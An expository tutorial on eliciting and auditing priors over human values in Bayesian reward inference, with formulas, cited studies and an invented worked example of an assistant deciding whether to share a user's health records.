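# Eliciting and auditing priors over human values in reward inference

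## What a prior over human values is and what it does

Reward inference is the practice of working out what a person values from the options they choose, the tasks they demonstrate and the ratings they give. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly study it as inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts from one and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Some researchers want to infer the reward function to understand a driver or a laboratory mouse, while others want to build a system that acts well on somebody's behalf.

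Behaviour alone rarely identifies a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. An expert keeps steering back to one state, and from there the next step leads at random to that same state or to either of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the steering. Ramachandran and Amir therefore computed a probability for every candidate reward function instead of trying to find a single one. Such a calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability distribution over possible values that the designer holds before seeing the choices in question.

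Methods without an explicit prior often contain an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an earlier algorithm, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero, provided the expert behaves optimally and the algorithm is given the expert's whole policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, reports that Choi and Kim recast most of the non-Bayesian algorithms of the time in the same way, each with its own prior.

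### Reward functions and reward weights

In its most general form a reward function is a long list of numbers, one for each state of the world. Nobody can state sensible beliefs about millions of such numbers, so designers usually describe each outcome by a few features and give each feature a weight:

R(outcome) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + … + θₙ × featureₙ

The features are known and the reward weights θ are not. A prior over human values is then, concretely, a probability distribution over θ.

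*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a prior over values. An assistant recommends flights to a simulated user and observes which of three flights the user picks. The user has a weight for each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. Each weight takes one of five values from −1 (a strong preference for low values) to 1 (a strong preference for high ones). This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible users after excluding the one with no preferences. Qiu and colleagues had to set the assistant's prior before the first interaction, and in most experiments they gave all 624 users equal probability.

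Calling such a distribution a prior over "values" uses the word loosely. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some values resist measurement on one scale, and that a single reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. They regard reward learning as suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off the relevant goods. Their objection applies to a choice the designer makes before specifying any prior, which is to represent values as a sum of chosen features. An audit of the prior can check the beliefs the designer holds within that representation, but it cannot correct the choice of representation.

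### Bayes' rule and the two usual choice models

Write D for the observed choices. Bayes' rule for rewards is

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of those choices if R were the person's true reward function. The left-hand side is the posterior, the updated distribution. P(D) is the same for every R and only rescales the results to add up to 1, so people often shorten the rule to "posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior".

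Because the prior is multiplied by the likelihood, a reward function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the person does. If two reward functions make the data equally probable, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the designer's prior.

The rule also works one choice at a time. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) formulates the flight task this way, using the posterior after each round as the prior for the next. An auditor cares mostly about the first prior, because it isn't based on any earlier data from the same person.

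The likelihood needs a model of how people turn values into choices. The usual one is noisy rationality, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in their value. For a person in situation s choosing action a,

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, R))

Here Q(s, a, R) is the action value, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) treats β as known and describes this as the usual practice.

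For a preference between two items the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score r and sets

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the basis of the most common kind of reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score the outputs of an AI system. Developers fit such a network by maximum likelihood: they look for the one set of scores that makes the recorded preferences most probable. That procedure yields a single reward function, and no prior appears in the formula.

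The two models are closely related. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. A pairwise comparison is a choice between two options, and in that case the paper's formula with β = 1 is the Bradley–Terry formula. Less obvious feedback, such as switching a robot off, also counts as a choice. The person has chosen "off" over letting the robot continue, and the robot can update on that choice as it would on any other. Inference from demonstrations, comparisons and interruptions together can therefore use a single prior over reward weights.

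The exponential formula describes people only roughly. Tan and colleagues point to framing effects, loss aversion and other systematic departures from optimal choice, which random noise around the best option does not reproduce. The Bayesian assistant in Qiu and colleagues' study assumed that users always pick the flight with the highest reward. It did well with simulated users, who did choose that way, but substantially worse with human participants, whose choices did not always match the preferences they had stated beforehand. A faulty choice model can therefore lead to wrong inferences even when the prior is excellent, so an auditor who sees strange conclusions should suspect both the choice model and the prior.

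### Why the posterior mean comes first

Ramachandran and Amir showed how an assistant can use a posterior over rewards to choose a single policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state). Suppose that the assistant knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the reward. A policy's loss is the difference between the best policy's value and its own, both measured under the true reward. The policy with the least expected loss is the one that would be optimal if the posterior mean reward were the true reward.

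The proof is short. For a fixed policy, the value of starting in a given state is a weighted sum of the rewards at all states, and the weights depend only on how often, and how soon, the policy visits each one. Value is therefore linear in the reward, and the expected value of a linear function is that function applied to the mean:

E[value of π under R] = value of π under E[R]

Maximising the left side over policies is the same as maximising the right. The value of the best policy under the true reward does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected loss. Later work relies on this result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) contains an adapted proof for expected return, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to identify the best policy in each environment. When the reward is a weighted sum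 of features, the mean reward can be computed from the mean weights. Tsvilodub and colleagues note this reduction in the flight task, where the best recommendation depends only on the average belief about each feature.

Ramachandran and Amir state this result for every way of combining losses across states (every norm), but their argument is secure when the losses are added up. Other norms also depend on whether losses in different states tend to occur together, which the mean doesn't show. The theorem also treats the posterior as final, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent can ask the person another question before acting. Finally, the theorem concerns averages, and Bajgar and colleagues caution that maximising expected return may not be enough where safety is critical. They ask instead for a policy that comes close to the best achievable return with high probability.

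Choi and Kim raised a different objection, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues summarise. The posterior mean blends in many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly, so the resulting policy can contradict what the expert did. Choi and Kim preferred the single most probable reward function. Their objection is fair if the goal is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, but the theorem supports using the mean to minimise average loss under uncertainty. For that purpose, the most probable reward function can be a dangerous substitute because it leaves out unlikely values with large stakes.

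The posterior mean of each weight is the first quantity for an auditor to check. If the assistant maximises expected reward, changing the prior can alter its actions only by shifting these means, so two very different priors that lead to the same means also lead to the same actions.

### Ana and her assistant

A small invented case makes these pieces concrete. An assistant handles offers from companies on behalf of a user, Ana. Each offer brings her some benefit and asks for access to personal data, either footage from her home camera or her health records. An offer is worth

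benefit − w × (home-camera exposure) − v × (health-record exposure)

to Ana, and turning it down is worth 0. The weights w and v measure how much she minds each kind of exposure, in the same units as the benefit. When she decides for herself she accepts with probability σ(value of the offer). This is noisy rationality with β = 1 and two options, or equally a Bradley–Terry comparison between the offer and nothing.

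The assistant's designer starts from the following prior:

| Weight | Possible values | Prior probabilities | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (home camera) | 0, 1, 4 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.85 |
| v (health records) | 1, 20 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.95 |

The designer also makes w and v independent, so learning about one weight gives no information about the other. Independence is a belief about people, like the rest of the prior, and it is debatable because someone who is relaxed about cameras may well be relaxed about medical files too.

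Ana now receives three camera offers, each with benefit 2, camera exposure 1 and no health-record exposure, and she accepts all three. Each offer is worth 2 − w to her. If w = 0 she accepts one with probability σ(2) = 0.881, if w = 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and if w = 4 with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. Three acceptances in a row have probability 0.683, 0.391 and 0.0017 respectively. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.3075, 0.1758 and 0.00017. These add up to 0.4835, and dividing by that total gives the posterior. The steps along the way look like this:

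| Offers accepted | P(w = 0) | P(w = 1) | P(w = 4) | Mean of w | Mean of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.850 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.446 | 0.016 | 0.511 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.407 | 0.002 | 0.417 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0.0004 | 0.365 | 1.95 |

The data have reduced the probability that Ana minds the camera a great deal from one in ten to less than one in two thousand. Part of this change comes from the choice model, though. If the assistant assumed Ana was perfectly rational, her first acceptance would rule out w = 4, and the other two values would each keep a probability of 0.5 however many such offers she accepted, because a perfectly rational Ana would accept under either value.

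The last column never changes, because none of the three offers exposed a health record and v therefore drops out of the likelihood.

Then a fourth offer arrives, with benefit 2 and health-record exposure 1, and this time the assistant decides for Ana. It follows the posterior-mean rule. The mean of v is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, so the offer's expected value is 2 − 1.95 = 0.05, and the assistant shares her records. Sharing also has a slightly smaller expected loss than refusing. If v is 20, sharing leaves her 18 worse off, which gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 18 = 0.90. If v is 1, refusing forgoes a gain of 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

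If p is the probability that v = 20, the mean of v is 1 + 19p, which exceeds 2 when p is above 1/19, or about 0.0526. The designer set p to 0.05, which gives a mean of 1.95. If the designer had set p to 0.053, the assistant would have refused, even with the same user and the same three observed choices. The possibility that v = 20 contributes 1.00 of the 1.95, more than half of the mean, although the designer gave it a probability of only 5%.

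Other decision rules switch from sharing to refusing at different values of p. An assistant that acted on the most probable value of v would share the records for any p below one half, even though at p = 0.4 sharing has an expected loss of 7.2 and refusing has one of 0.6. A rule similar to that of Bajgar and colleagues, which required a result within 1 of the best possible with probability at least 0.99, would refuse at the designer's p of 0.05, because Ana never loses more than 1 if the assistant refuses, while sharing fails the requirement with probability 0.05. That rule also depends on the prior over v, since the assistant has no other information about v.

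A poor prior does less harm when the user's choices give evidence about every weight. Qiu and colleagues trained three copies of the language model Gemma 2 to imitate three Bayesian flight assistants that differed only in their priors. One prior was uniform, which matched the simulated users, another came from Gemma's stated expectations about travellers, and the third reversed those expectations. The copy trained on the uniform prior was the most accurate, followed closely by the one trained on Gemma's expectations. The copy trained on the reversed prior did clearly worse, though still far better than the model before training. This evidence is indirect because it measures the imitators, not the Bayesian assistants. But the flights on offer could differ in all four features, so a user's choices could correct a wrong belief about any of them, whereas choices among Ana's camera offers could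 not correct a wrong belief about v.

### What an auditor asks of a prior

Someone who has to approve Ana's assistant would first want to know where the prior came from. The 0.05 might come from a survey of patients, an expert's judgement, a language model's answer, or a programmer who picked a round number, and the table of probabilities would look the same in every case.

The auditor would also ask what the prior predicts, because few people can say whether 0.05 is the right probability for a weight of 20. Combined with the choice model, the prior implies how often someone like Ana would accept an offer for her records, and people who know patients can compare that rate with their experience.

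Finally, the auditor would ask which decisions depend on the prior. The assistant would accept another camera offer with benefit 2 under almost any reasonable prior on w, because Ana's own choices support accepting it. But its decision to share her health records depends on whether one number in the prior, which she has never had a chance to correct, is above or below 1/19.

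## Choosing a starting prior and reading what it implies

Ana's designer could write out a probability for every value of w and v. With hundreds of states or dozens of features, nobody can do that, so researchers pick a standard family of distributions and set one or two numbers in it. Each family implies an assumption about what people value, often a stronger one than the designer intended.

### The standard families

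In this table, r is the reward of one state or the weight on one feature. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the formulas omit the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Family | Formula | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant for −M ≤ r ≤ M, zero outside | All values within the bound are equally likely and none lies beyond it |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are modest and very large ones almost never occur |
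| Laplacian | ∝ exp(−∣r∣/b) | Most rewards are negligible and a few are large |
| Beta | ∝ r^(−1/2) × (M − r)^(−1/2), for 0 < r < M | Rewards bunch near the bottom and the top of the range |
| Ising | ∝ exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s)), first sum over neighbouring states | Neighbouring states have similar rewards, if J is negative |
| Gaussian process | jointly Gaussian, with covariance a × exp(−½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²) | Situations with similar features x have similar rewards |

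Ramachandran and Amir proposed the first five. They recommended the uniform prior for designers who know nothing about the rewards, the Gaussian or Laplacian for problems where most states hardly matter, and the Beta for planning problems with a few valuable goal states. Under these four priors, the reward of one state gives no information about the reward of another.

The Gaussian and the Laplacian differ in the tails, though they look alike on a graph. If both have standard deviation 1, the Gaussian gives a probability of about 0.00006 to a reward more than 4 away from zero, and the Laplacian gives 0.0035, about 55 times as much. The Laplacian also puts more probability very close to zero, so it suits a designer who has listed many features and suspects that a person cares about only a few of them.

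The Beta formula doesn't quite match the belief Ramachandran and Amir wanted it to express. It is symmetric, with about 20% of its probability in the top tenth of the range and another 20% in the bottom tenth. In a world of 100 states, we would expect about 20 goals with near-maximal reward, which is more than "a few". Unequal exponents would fix this.

Gaussian and Laplacian priors are usually centred at zero, which is a substantive choice. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defends it by arguing that assuming no reward in poorly observed states is generally safer than inventing incentives there. For Ana it would be riskier, because a prior on v centred at zero has mean zero whatever its width, so the assistant would value the health-record offer at 2 and accept it without hesitation.

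Experiments often give a method the prior that generated the problem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, checked their posteriors on 100 small grid worlds with Gaussian rewards. Their 90% intervals contained the true reward at 90% of the states. This shows that the approximation works when rewards are Gaussian, but real people's rewards may not be.

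### Priors that link one reward to another

Ramachandran and Amir designed their Ising prior for adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours should usually have similar rewards, because most facts don't affect the reward at any given moment. For example, a locked door elsewhere is irrelevant when the agent is picking up the treasure. The constant J sets how strongly the prior favours similar rewards for neighbours, and H shifts all rewards up or down.

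To test the idea, they generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. They then ran the same inference method with uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors on games of between 10 and 1,000 states. The Ising prior did "significantly better", meaning that the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones. However, they showed the result only as a graph, with no numbers in the text, and they had picked a domain where they expected the Ising prior's assumptions to hold. The experiment remains one of the few direct comparisons of reward priors.

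Closeness to the true reward isn't the same as good decisions, though. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured both. They drew reward weights for the regions of a grid from a Gaussian, then computed posterior means from ten demonstrations, once with a uniform prior and once with the true Gaussian. Averages over ten data sets were:

| Grid size | Number of weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
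|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The correct prior cut the error in the weights by a factor of about four every time, but it improved the resulting policy in only two of the four cases. Scale probably explains part of this, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number can increase their distance from the truth but leaves the best policy unchanged. So the adventure-game result is evidence that a well-chosen prior recovers rewards better, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would have played better.

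A Gaussian prior can also link the rewards of different states. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) contrasts a "white noise" prior, under which every state's reward is independent, with a "Dirichlet" prior that penalises squared differences between the rewards of related states.

Gaussian processes extend the idea from neighbouring states to states with similar features. In the last row of the table, a is the overall variance and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. If λ is 1 and two situations differ by 1 in a single feature, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61. If they differ by 3, the correlation falls to 0.01. A feature with λ near zero has almost no effect on the reward. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun estimated a and the λs from the demonstrations, with a penalty that pushed most λs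 towards zero. Their test world was a grid scattered with coloured objects, where the reward depended on being close to two particular colours at once. With 16 or more demonstrations, the rewards the method found led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. A Laplacian prior helped a competing method ignore the irrelevant colours, but that method could only add features up, so it couldn't represent the combination. Because the two methods differed in the form of the reward function as well as the prior, the better result can't be attributed to the prior alone.

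Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption makes it hard for a standard Gaussian process to represent rewards that stay constant over wide regions and then change abruptly. Many human values may have this shape, such as a rule that some kinds of data never leave the house.

### Methods that seem to have no prior

Choi and Kim also showed how to find the prior in a method that doesn't mention one. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

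log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) + log P(R) + constant

Many non-Bayesian algorithms try to find the reward function that maximizes fit to the demonstrations minus a penalty. If we read the fit as the log-likelihood and the penalty as the negative log-prior, this is a search for the most probable reward function given the demonstrations. For instance, a penalty of λθ² corresponds to a Gaussian prior on θ with variance 1/(2λ), and no penalty corresponds to a uniform prior.

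They worked out the priors implied by five algorithms. Maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by a margin, has a Gaussian prior (in a version without its usual loss function). The other four have uniform priors: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, policy matching, MWAL (a game-theoretic method), and the version of Ng and Russell's algorithm that learns from sampled demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir had found a Laplacian prior in Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known policy, so Ng and Russell's two algorithms make different assumptions about human rewards.

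The equivalence is not exact. Choi and Kim exponentiate each fit score and treat the result as a likelihood, but a real likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible data for every reward function, and an exponentiated score generally doesn't. Getting a proper likelihood requires moving the correction factor into the prior, which is then no longer uniform. An auditor can still use the result to ask for the penalty term and treat it as a statement about values. The same reasoning applies to reward models trained by maximum likelihood, where the implicit prior is uniform over network parameters that hardly anyone has beliefs about.

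### Uniform priors are common and not neutral

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the uniform prior over bounded rewards the most popular in the literature. Authors tend to adopt it in a single sentence. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reasons that with no information about the weights, a uniform distribution over the unit ball is "a very natural choice". Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used a Beta prior in their experiments with both parameters set to 1, which makes it flat. They also blamed the weak results of Ramachandran and Amir's method on its "very restrictive prior". This explanation was a guess, and they had found that the method's starting point mattered most.

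The habit of assuming a uniform prior matters more when the output is a safety guarantee. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) computes an upper limit on how much worse a robot's policy might be than the best one, with a hospital robot that lifts patients as the motivating case. The limit is computed by sampling reward functions from the posterior, so it is only as trustworthy as the prior. The paper assumes a uniform prior and leaves the effect of other priors to future work. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) also uses a uniform prior, for a robot that decides when it has seen enough demonstrations, and notes that other priors are possible.

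These flat priors have consequences that few people would endorse. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a uniform prior on the unit ball favors long weight vectors. With ten features, it puts 65% of its probability on vectors longer than 0.9, and with fifty features, more than 99%. Under noisy rationality, longer weight vectors mean more consistent choices, so the designer has unknowingly assumed that people who care about more things also care more strongly.

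Brown and Niekum's version requires the sizes of all the weights to add up to 1. For Ana, this would make w and v dependent. Her decisions about cameras would change the estimate of v, even though they involve no health records, because the other weights must offset any change in the size of one weight.

Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that a prior that is flat over rewards need not be flat over behaviour. For example, suppose a person chooses between door A, which leads to one room, and door B, which leads to a corridor where they pick one of two rooms. If each room's reward is independent and drawn from the same uniform distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so a rational person takes door B with probability 2/3. A prior that was flat over policies (which door to take, and which room to pick behind B) would make that probability 1/2. Lazzati and Metelli prefer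 neutrality over policies and construct priors that achieve it by placing limits on the values and advantages that a reward function induces, instead of on the reward itself.

Their construction makes the prior depend on the layout of the building, so it may not stay neutral in another one. They accept this because they use the prior as a mathematical device for averaging over reward functions and don't claim that anybody's values are drawn from it. A designer who wants the prior to describe Ana can't justify that dependence this way. Her feelings about health records shouldn't depend on which offers are available, and 2/3 is a sensible probability for door B. But that probability does mean that "uninformative" is an incomplete description until the designer says what the prior is uninformative about.

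### Bounds and units can decide the case

Suppose the designer of Ana's assistant replaces the two-point prior on v with a uniform prior between 0 and M to express ignorance. The mean of v is then M/2, and the assistant shares Ana's records when that mean is below 2, so it shares if M is less than 4 and refuses otherwise. M looks like a technical setting, and a programmer might choose 1, 10 or 100 without thinking about health records.

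After fixing the range, the designer still has to choose the scale on which the prior is flat. Suppose v, the benefit Ana would need for one unit of exposure, lies between 0.1 and 20. One designer makes v itself uniform. Another thinks in orders of magnitude and makes log v uniform. A third thinks about how much exposure Ana would accept for one unit of benefit, and makes 1/v uniform.

| Flat in | Mean of v | Probability that v exceeds 2 | Expected value of the offer | Decision |
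|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10.05 | 0.90 | −8.05 | refuse |
| log v | 3.76 | 0.43 | −1.76 | refuse |
| 1/v | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.47 | share |

All three designers could truthfully report a uniform prior over the same range. The differences arise because equal steps in 1/v are unequal steps in v. Half the range of 1/v, from about 5 to 10, corresponds to values of v between 0.1 and 0.2.

On the logarithmic scale, even the lower bound can change what the assistant does. The mean of v is the width of the range divided by ln(upper bound/lower bound). If the designer reduces the lower bound from 0.1 to below about 0.0009, the mean drops below 2 and the assistant shares. Yet a v of 0.1 and a v of 0.0009 both mean that Ana hardly cares, and nobody could tell people with these two values apart by watching them.

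Removing the bounds altogether doesn't help. Ramachandran and Amir suggested that a designer who didn't want to name a maximum could try an improper prior, a constant that extends to infinity and so has no finite total. Data can sometimes turn such a prior into a proper posterior. If the prior on w is flat from 0 upwards, Ana's three acceptances are enough, because they become exponentially less likely as w grows. But the posterior for v remains an infinite flat line with no mean. Lazzati and Metelli reject the improper prior for a related reason, because the reward functions that fit an expert's behaviour form an unbounded set and the average over them diverges.

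Bounds on the rewards can also shift the mean of an informative prior without anyone noticing. Choi and Kim argue against the posterior mean using a chain of five states, where the true rewards are 0.1 and 1 at the two ends and 0 in between. They gave the end rewards Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred on the true values, and restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. The posterior mean still led to the wrong action in one state, compared with two under uniform priors. But truncating the Gaussians to that range moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The priors were therefore no longer centred on the true rewards, which makes the example weaker evidence against the posterior mean than it appears.

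### Cromwell's rule

Since no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, a designer should give some probability to everything that isn't logically impossible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

Suppose the designer had left out w = 4 and given w = 0 and w = 1 a probability of one half each. Another user, Ben, minds cameras a great deal and refuses ten camera offers in a row, each with benefit 2 and exposure 1. The assistant becomes 99.97% certain that w is 1, because that is the higher of the two values it can consider. It then values the eleventh offer at 2 − 1 = 1 and accepts it for him. More refusals would only make it more certain, so it would have no reason to ask him.

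If the designer had assigned a probability of 0.001 to w = 4, five refusals would have raised the mean of w above 2, and the assistant would have started refusing. After ten refusals, the probability of w = 4 would have been 0.997.

Uniform and Beta priors break the rule at their bounds. Gaussian, Laplacian and Gaussian process priors have no bounds but can come close to breaking it. A Gaussian for v with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a density at 20 roughly 10⁷⁸ times smaller than at its peak. Every family breaks the rule for features the designer left out, because leaving out a feature is the same as being certain its weight is zero. If Ana objects to companies that resell data and the reward function has no term for reselling, the assistant can't learn about her objection from any of her choices.

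Cromwell's rule requires only that the probability be above zero. This is enough for w, because the assistant can update the probability from Ben's refusals. For v, the rule allows both 0.0001 and 0.05, and without data on v the assistant keeps whichever the designer chose.

### Simulating choices before seeing any

An auditor can find out what a prior predicts with a prior predictive check. It uses the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible choice y before any data:

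P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ)

with the sum running over all values of the weights (or an integral, if they are continuous). The check comes from applied Bayesian statistics, and someone setting a reward prior can carry it over as follows.

1. Write down some situations the assistant will face, including ones on which no data will arrive and ones with unusually high or low stakes.
2. Before simulating anything, write down which results would be absurd.
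3. Draw a set of weights from the prior. This is one imaginary person.
4. Simulate that person's choices in every situation, using the same choice model as the inference.
5. Repeat for a thousand or more people, and look at the spread between individuals as well as the averages.
6. If something absurd turns up, find out whether the prior or the choice model produced it, change that part, and record the change and the reason.

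In Ana's case the sums are easy enough to do exactly. Under the original prior (v = 1 with probability 0.95 and v = 20 with probability 0.05), the predicted share of people who accept one unit of health-record exposure is:

| Benefit offered | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who accept | 26% | 69% | 94% | 95% | 99% |

Two of these numbers look wrong. The first is that a quarter of people would hand over their health records for nothing, which is mainly due to the choice model. Someone with v = 1 loses 1 by accepting, but with β = 1 still accepts 27% of the time. Raising β to 3 lowers that to about 5%. The second is that raising the benefit from 6 to 14 persuades almost nobody else. This comes from the prior, which contains people who hardly mind sharing their records and people who mind enormously, but no one in between.

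The check also separates the three flat priors. For the offer with benefit 2, the prior that is flat in v predicts that 10% of people accept, the one flat in log v predicts 49%, and the one flat in 1/v predicts 81%. Someone who has run a patient registry could probably rule out at least one of these, even if they couldn't say which scale the prior should be flat on.

The check is too coarse to settle a close decision. Moving the probability of v = 20 from 0.05 to 0.053 reverses what the assistant does with Ana's records, but changes the predicted acceptance rate only from 69.5% to 69.2%. The check also depends on which situations are simulated. At a benefit of 2, people with v = 8 and people with v = 20 both refuse almost every time, so the simulation looks the same whichever value the designer gives the worried minority. The choice still affects the decision, because with v = 8 the mean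 would be 1.35 and the assistant would share comfortably. The two groups respond differently only to offers with a benefit of 10 or more, so the list in step 1 needs to include extreme stakes.

### How much information to put in

Many Bayesian statisticians recommend a weakly informative prior, which makes absurd values improbable but deliberately contains less information than the designer has. Choi and Kim, for example, used one to infer drivers' reward weights in a simulated car race. They centred the goal weight at 1 because they assumed that the driver wanted to reach the finish, centred the four weights for speed and for leaving the track at 0, and gave all five a variance of 1. For a cautious driver, the inferred weights were close to the true ones and led to the best policy. For a fast driver, the posterior mean of the high-speed weight was 0.32, compared with a true value of 0.10,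 and the resulting policy took 33 steps to finish, compared with the driver's 20. They tried only one prior in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to the prior.

The main argument for weakly informative priors is that flat priors can imply strong and implausible assumptions about behavior. For example, if v is uniform between 0.1 and 20, nine people in ten would turn down a benefit of 2. A weakly informative prior avoids such results and makes its assumptions explicit, so a reviewer can dispute them. Even if the prior is somewhat off, it does little harm when there is plenty of choice data. A designer who has data from many other people can instead learn the prior from them with a hierarchical model, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest for populations.

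But "weakly" describes the prior relative to the data, and there are no data on v. Suppose the designer uses the positive half of a Gaussian centred at zero, a common default for quantities that can't be negative. Its mean is about 0.8 times its scale, so the assistant shares Ana's records if the scale is below 2.5 and refuses if it is above. Another common default is the half-Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (v/s)²). With s = 2, half of its probability is below 2, but its tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. An assistant that follows the posterior mean would then refuse to share the records, however large the benefit. With plenty of data, a statistician could use either default and get nearly the same answer.

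Letting the designer decide what is absurd is also risky. Real patients with a stigmatised diagnosis may refuse a benefit of 15 to protect a medical file, but a designer who sees a simulated patient do this may think the prior is flawed and delete v = 20. The simulated choices would then look more ordinary, but the mean of v would fall to 1, and the assistant would share every new user's records, including those of the people who mind most.

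## Finding what behaviour can never correct

Ana's three choices about cameras did not move the assistant's beliefs about v from the designer's prior, and three hundred more such choices would not have moved them either. The cause is non-identifiability, which means that different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of that behaviour can distinguish them. An auditor can usually work out in advance where this will happen.

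### Why part of the prior survives any amount of data

Suppose the likelihood depends on the reward weights θ only through some summary of them, s. For Ana's camera offers the summary is w. Weights with the same summary make the data equally probable, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the prior. Among all the weights that share a summary, the posterior is therefore identical to the prior:

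P(θ | s, D) = P(θ | s)

Adding up over the possible summaries gives the whole posterior:

P(θ | D) = Σ P(θ | s) × P(s | D)

The data affect only the second factor. Even if the assistant had unlimited data and knew s exactly, it would still have to take P(θ | s) from the designer. This standard result in Bayesian statistics applies unchanged to reward inference.

### Looking for the blind directions

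For one-off choices and a reward that adds up weighted features, an auditor can find what the data miss with some linear algebra.

1. For each choice in the data, write down how the options differed in each feature with an unknown weight. Each of Ana's camera offers differs from refusing by 1 unit of camera exposure and 0 units of health-record exposure, which gives the row (1, 0).
2. Look for changes to the weights that every row multiplies to zero. Such changes leave all the predicted choices as they were. For Ana, any change to v alone qualifies.
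3. Write the same kind of row for each decision the assistant will make by itself. If that row is a weighted sum of rows in the data, enough data of the same kind will settle the decision. Otherwise the prior always plays a part. The health-record offer has the row (0, 1), which no multiple of (1, 0) can produce.

Features that always vary together are harder to spot than features that never vary. If every company that wanted camera footage also wanted the same amount of health records, Ana's choices would depend only on w + v.

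A feature that hardly varies is nearly as bad as one that never varies. Suppose some of the camera offers also exposed 0.01 units of health records. The data would then bear on v, but only weakly. Someone with w = 0 would accept such an offer with probability 0.880 if v were 1 and 0.858 if v were 20, so it would take 28 acceptances in a row to halve the odds of v = 20 against v = 1.

An unknown β also creates a blind direction, because the noisy-rationality model multiplies an offer's value by β. Someone who accepts 73% of offers with benefit 2 and camera exposure 1 might have β = 1 and w = 1, or β = 0.5 and w = 0. Their choices on offers with other benefits would distinguish these two possibilities.

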